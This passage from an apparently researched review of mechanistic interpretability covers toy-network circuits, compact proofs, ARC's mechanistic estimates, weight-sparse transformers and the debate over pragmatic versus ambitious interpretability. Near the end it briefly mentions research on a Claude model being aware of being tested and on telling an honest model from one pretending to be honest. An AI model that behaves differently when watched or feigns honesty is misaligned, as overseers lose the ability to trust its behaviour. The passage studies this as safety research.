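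The two heads approximately compute a sum and a difference. For the example above, one adds Mary and John, and the other adds Mary and subtracts John:

$$(\text{Mary}+\text{John}) + (\text{Mary}-\text{John}) = 2\,\text{Mary}$$

Adhikari describes the second head as attending to the repeated name and to whichever of the first two names differs from it. This can be true only on average, because in a single layer the relative attention to the first two names can't depend on which of them is repeated.

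A network with two layers of one head each also solved the task, by using the first layer's output in the second. The 2025 version of the paper attributes this mainly to the second head's queries and values, but the published version with the same title, Adhikari (2026), attributes it mainly to queries and keys. This mechanism is therefore less certain than the sum and difference.

The tiny network's algorithm and circuit both differ from those reported in GPT-2. Adhikari suggests that pretrained circuits may be more complex than necessary because the model has to do many other tasks. But the tiny network also had an easier problem. The repeated name was always in the same position, so the network could add the first two names and subtract the third without detecting a repeated name. There were only six names and 60 possible inputs, and every training batch contained all of them, so perfect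 accuracy does not show that the method works on unseen inputs. GPT-2 has to handle names in sentences of many different forms, so the two-head circuit gives little reason to think that GPT-2's larger circuit is unnecessarily complex.

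## How complete the explanations are and whether the methods scale

Nearly every explanation in the previous sections has a gap. For example, Nanda and colleagues did not explain how the ReLU layer multiplies, and Li and colleagues did not explain how a transformer layer combines two permutations. Researchers need a standard for completeness to judge how serious such gaps are. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) requires the steps of an explanation to match the network's activations at each layer, not only its outputs, but does not specify how close the match has to be. Two other standards score an explanation by using it to predict the network's accuracy.

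### Scoring an explanation by the proof it allows

Running a network on every possible input proves its accuracy without requiring any understanding of how it works, but takes a lot of computation. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues asked whether an explanation of how the network works makes a shorter proof possible. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layer, to output the largest of four integers from 0 to 63. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

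The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number raises its attention score by about 1.24, which multiplies its share of attention by about 3.4. In the list 12, 49, 50, 7, the 50 gets about 77% of the attention and the 49 gets nearly all the rest.

Each proof uses a program that reads the weights and calculates an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. The program assumes the worst case for anything the explanation doesn't cover, as in the proofs for permutation networks described earlier. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 such programs and measured each proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations its program performs.

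| What the proof relies on | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Running every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Treating attention, copying and the direct path separately | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also, attention depends mainly on a number's size | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also, simpler approximations of two matrices | 2²¹ | 61.0% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first because it checks only lists with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For the list 12, 49, 50, 7, it checks lists that combine 50 and 7 with either 12 or 49, but not both. Gross and colleagues proved that if this kind of network gets all those simpler lists right, it also gets the original list right.

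Shorter proofs use more of the explanation but guarantee less, because the explanation is only approximately true. Some proofs assume that attention scores depend only on the number's size. These proofs gave tighter guarantees for networks in which that assumption was more accurate, even among proofs of equal length, so the tightness of the guarantee is a loose measure of the explanation's faithfulness. In the kind of proof with the clearest trend, the accuracy of the assumption explained 41% of the variance in tightness.

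*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to assess the accuracy and simplicity of causal explanations produced by any method. But a good explanation can still lead to a proof with a weak guarantee. Gross and colleagues also tried simplifying each of the matrices that are multiplied to give the attention scores. The actual error in the scores was small, but the largest error that the separate errors could combine to produce was orders of magnitude larger, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors do not build up. One remedy they suggest is to estimate what typically happens instead of proving what must happen.

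### Estimating accuracy from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded the work on compact proofs, treats an explanation of a trained network as a mechanistic estimate, a prediction of the network's accuracy deduced from its weights rather than from running it on samples. An early example is *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (Gabriel Wu, 2024), which estimates the average probability that a maximum-finding network gives to the correct answer.

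In January 2026 ARC released *AlgZoo*, a collection of recurrent networks and transformers trained on algorithmic tasks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. It proposes two ways of grading an estimate. One compares it with random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. If a network's accuracy is p, testing it on N random inputs typically gives an error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

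If a network's accuracy is 95.3%, estimating it from 10,000 samples gives an error of about 0.2 percentage points. ARC conjectures that, with suitable advice about the network, some mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling.

The other grade, called surprise accounting, counts coincidences in bits. An observation that had probability p contributes log₂(1/p) bits, so finding that a weight is positive when either sign was equally likely contributes one bit. The total includes the surprise in the explanation's own checks and any remaining surprise about the accuracy. ARC considers a network fully understood if this total is no greater than the bits of optimization that training used to select the weights. A larger total would mean that the explanation relies on coincidences that training did not need to produce.

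This standard is demanding but hard to apply exactly, because the amount of optimization is unknown. The number of bits needed to store the weights is only an upper limit on that amount.

### Networks with 10, 32 and 432 parameters

ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The state vector h starts at zero, and the network updates it for each number x:

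$$h_{t+1}=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{hh}h_t+W_{hi}x_t),\qquad \text{logits}=W_{oh}h_n$$

A network with d neurons that reads n numbers has d² + d + nd parameters in its three matrices. The smallest network has two neurons and reads two numbers, so it has 10 parameters. Its task is to find the smaller of the two numbers.

We can write down weights that do this perfectly. After reading $x_0$, the neurons hold $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_0)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_0)$. Their difference is $x_0$, so the next step can compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_0)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_0-x_1)$. Only one of these is positive, and it shows which number is smaller.

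The trained network has weights with the same signs but different sizes. The difference between its two logits is

$$a_0x_0-a_1x_1$$

where the positive coefficients $a_0$ and $a_1$ take different values in six regions of the plane of possible inputs. In four regions, the answer is right as long as the correct coefficient is the larger. The other two contain the line $x_0=x_1$, so there the coefficients have to be almost equal. They differ by about 1 part in 2¹¹, which tilts the network's dividing line slightly away from the correct one. The network is wrong for inputs between the two lines, a share of about

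$$\frac{1}{2\pi\times 2^{11}}\approx\frac{1}{13{,}000}$$

This estimate is very close to the measured error rate and takes only a few operations to calculate, while sampling would need tens of thousands of inputs. The surprise adds up as follows.

| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| Signs of the 10 weights, and whether 4 of them are larger than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which coefficient is larger in four regions | 4 |
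| Near-equality in the other two regions, 11 bits each | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

ARC thinks training plausibly used about 40 bits of optimization, so it is fairly comfortable calling the analysis a full understanding. But the analysis involves checking the regions one by one, and the number of regions can grow exponentially in deeper networks.

The next network has four neurons, reads three numbers and is 98.5% accurate. ARC used approximate symmetries among the network's 32 parameters to reduce the number of checks. The resulting estimate is roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC believes that it more or less fully understands this network, but is less sure of this than it is for the smaller network. ARC also used the analysis to build an improved version by hand that is 99.99% accurate.

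The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is 95.3% accurate. Two of its neurons, numbers 2 and 4, keep track of the largest number so far. Their weights are approximately

$$h_2\leftarrow\mathrm{ReLU}(h_2+h_4),\qquad h_4\leftarrow\mathrm{ReLU}(x-h_2-h_4)$$

For the list 1, 3, 2, 5, they take these values:

| Number just read | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 2: largest before this number | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
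| Neuron 4: increase in the largest | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum: largest so far | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

Neuron 7 subtracts the latest number from the largest so far. Neurons 6 and 1 do something similar, but each leaves one recent number out of the maximum. This helps find the second-largest number, which is the maximum of the rest when the largest is left out. ARC built a network by hand that leaves out each of the ten numbers in turn, and it reached 99% accuracy. It needs 22 neurons, more than the trained network has, so the trained network can't be an exact copy of it.

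That leaves 11 neurons, most of which have denser connections. The formulas for the other five are also approximate, and ARC has not worked out how their errors affect the answers, so the analysis doesn't give a good estimate of the network's accuracy. ARC has made this an open challenge and says that matching the performance of sampling would be a major research breakthrough.

Readers took up the challenge in the comments. One found that four of the neurons receive inputs from the previous state that are almost linear in the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest appeared. This description explained 99.2% of the variance, but the analysis left 10 neurons unexamined and did not show how the network stores the position of the second-largest number.

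Martin Keane analyzed the whole state vector. Setting every input except the two largest to zero raised accuracy to 100%, so the smaller numbers mainly act as noise. With only two numbers left, the state moves along a spiral as the network reads on, and the angle along the spiral indicates a position. A smaller shift in the state indicates whether the larger number comes first. Keane also found that the pattern of active neurons is fairly stable, so a single matrix can replace the steps after the second number.

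This goes well beyond the five neurons, but it needs a different matrix for each pair of positions. Another commenter pointed out that a mechanistic estimate would have to deduce such patterns from the weights instead of observing them. Keane reported getting close, but the comments don't include a finished estimate.

### Starting again from random networks

ARC has also tried to automate estimation, beginning with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculate how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer by tracking its mean, its covariance and, for more precise estimates, further measures of how far it is from a normal distribution. For random ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, their method beat sampling across a wide range of computing budgets,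 in some cases by a factor of more than 100. They proved a similar advantage for very wide networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, but not for ReLU networks.

These methods break down as networks get deeper. ARC therefore organized a contest to improve them, and *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* encourages contestants to use language models. The first phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons. Contestant jamesrahenry reports in *predicting a network without running* (August 2026) that sampling with carefully chosen inputs did best. One team calculated that even a perfect version of the standard formula method would have placed only about fifth. Contestants disclosed in nearly all the final write-ups that AI agents had run most of the experiments under human direction.

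According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the second phase used wider and shallower networks, with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons. The contestant's measurements suggest that formulas should beat sampling at that size.

A random network has no learned algorithm, so success in this contest would not explain any trained network. Success could still help with the problem that made the shortest compact proofs fail, which is predicting how unstructured errors combine. ARC hopes to adapt the methods to each step of training, but acknowledges that even the work on random networks is incomplete.

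### Several explanations that pass the same tests

An accurate estimate would not show that an explanation is the only one. The tiny XOR network described earlier had many circuits that worked on their own, and Méloux and colleagues counted 159 places in it where one of two candidate algorithms matched perfectly under intervention. In their wider experiments, fewer than 2% of networks had exactly one such match, and none had exactly one valid interpretation of its circuits. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the options to one either.

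Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They searched only its last few layers, which were three neurons wide, because the earlier layers were too large, and found 3,209 valid circuits. This shows that the problem also occurs outside logic gates, but it is weak evidence about large networks because the part they searched was tiny.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each network has one idealized internal explanation, which researchers should try to recover. The XOR results show that the usual tests can't identify this explanation, though they don't refute the claim that it exists. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter test, in which an explanation must account for all of the network's states and justify leaving out any component.

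ARC wants to predict how often a network fails. Two incompatible explanations could give the same correct prediction, so having several explanations is not a problem for that purpose. But someone who wants to edit one step of the algorithm needs to know where that step is.

### Whether toy tasks are too convenient

A common criticism of this research is that researchers choose tasks whose solutions they will recognize, so their successes may not show that the methods work on networks whose algorithms nobody can guess in advance. Stephen Casper tested this by challenging others to find the secret labelling rules that two networks had learned. *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)* recounts that Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn worked out the rule for the first, an image classifier. They did not find the rule for the second, a transformer, but made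 a strong case that recovering it was not tractable. Casper marked the challenge as solved, with an asterisk.

The second result supports the critics, since a simple rule behind the data does not guarantee a readable rule in the weights. Some of the studies described earlier also support them. Zhong and colleagues, for example, could apply their Clock and Pizza analysis only to the minority of transformers whose embeddings formed clean circles. That analysis also needed revision after others examined the same networks, so even a clean result on a toy task may not be final.

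Critics also object that the methods take too much manual work to apply to large models. ARC largely agrees. It describes its analysis of the AlgZoo networks as a warm-up and wants a method that an algorithm can carry out, even if no human can follow the result.

ARC still defends studying small networks. It argues that language models can easily perform the AlgZoo tasks, so anyone hoping to understand these models completely should first be able to understand a network with a few hundred parameters. ARC thinks researchers have put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex models compared with partly understanding very complex ones. The argument is convincing for complete understanding but does not apply to partial understanding, since researchers have already found induction heads and a shared adder in language models without first fully understanding small networks.

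Those matches are also the best evidence against the claim that nothing transfers. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* adds that the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for state-space models, a family of recurrent networks. In that case, researchers transferred an idea about what an attention head can do, not a complete account of a network.

### Training a language model to have simple circuits

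Researchers can also try to make a realistic model easier to read, instead of choosing an easier task. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

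They then looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks, replacing everything outside it with average activations. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit while keeping the rest of the model severely damaged performance on the task.

One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. A neuron in the first MLP layer detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string. The circuit has nine connections, but its main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, so they probably have other uses.

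Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages an opening-bracket signal over all the tokens so far and compares the result with a threshold. Since the average shrinks as the list grows, Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed. The small bracket networks described earlier avoid this problem by comparing the share of brackets with the share of the start token.

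The lists on which the model failed are better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's small size, because the explanation predicted the model's behaviour on inputs that the researchers had not used to find it. But the researchers interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) gives broader evidence, reporting that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

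The main drawback of sparse models is that they are extremely inefficient to train and run, according to Gao and colleagues, who also describe them as unlikely ever to match the best ordinary models. They had not managed to keep the circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of non-zero weights. To explain existing models, they train a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of an ordinary model and back. Their results with this method are preliminary.

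### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

Neel Nanda, the first author of the modular addition account, now leads a Google DeepMind team that has moved away from complete reverse-engineering. According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead. In late 2025 the team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which proposes working directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measuring progress on related test tasks. It also recommends trying simple methods first, such as prompting a model or reading its written reasoning, and developing new ones only if those fail.

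In the 1 December talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) gave an example from Anthropic's research on whether a Claude Sonnet model was aware of being tested. Adding a vector to the model's activations worked better than more complex methods. This is good evidence that researchers can influence a model without fully understanding it, but weaker evidence about future models, which may behave differently.

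Leo Gao of OpenAI made that objection in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published the same month. Gao argues that a method is more likely to keep working on new kinds of AI if researchers know why it works. Researchers could also use a mechanistic account to distinguish between hypotheses that predict the same behaviour, such as whether a model is honest or pretending to be. As evidence of progress, Gao compares the sparse circuits with the 2022 account of how GPT-2 identifies indirect objects, which needed more than two dozen whole attention heads. The sparse circuits explain tasks of roughly similar complexity with about six neurons and attention channels. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is uneven, because OpenAI trained the sparse models to be readable.

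A commenter replied that no human could hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the model, which is difficult because components can compensate for one another. The commenter saw little reason to call the work ambitious if researchers settle for answers that are only probably right, but still wanted it to continue, partly because it may apply to very different future systems. Another commenter, responding to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, objected to choosing research by its expected use, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world.

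Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible but thinks the possible benefits justify trying. Gao also says the field is far from full understanding, since every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise.
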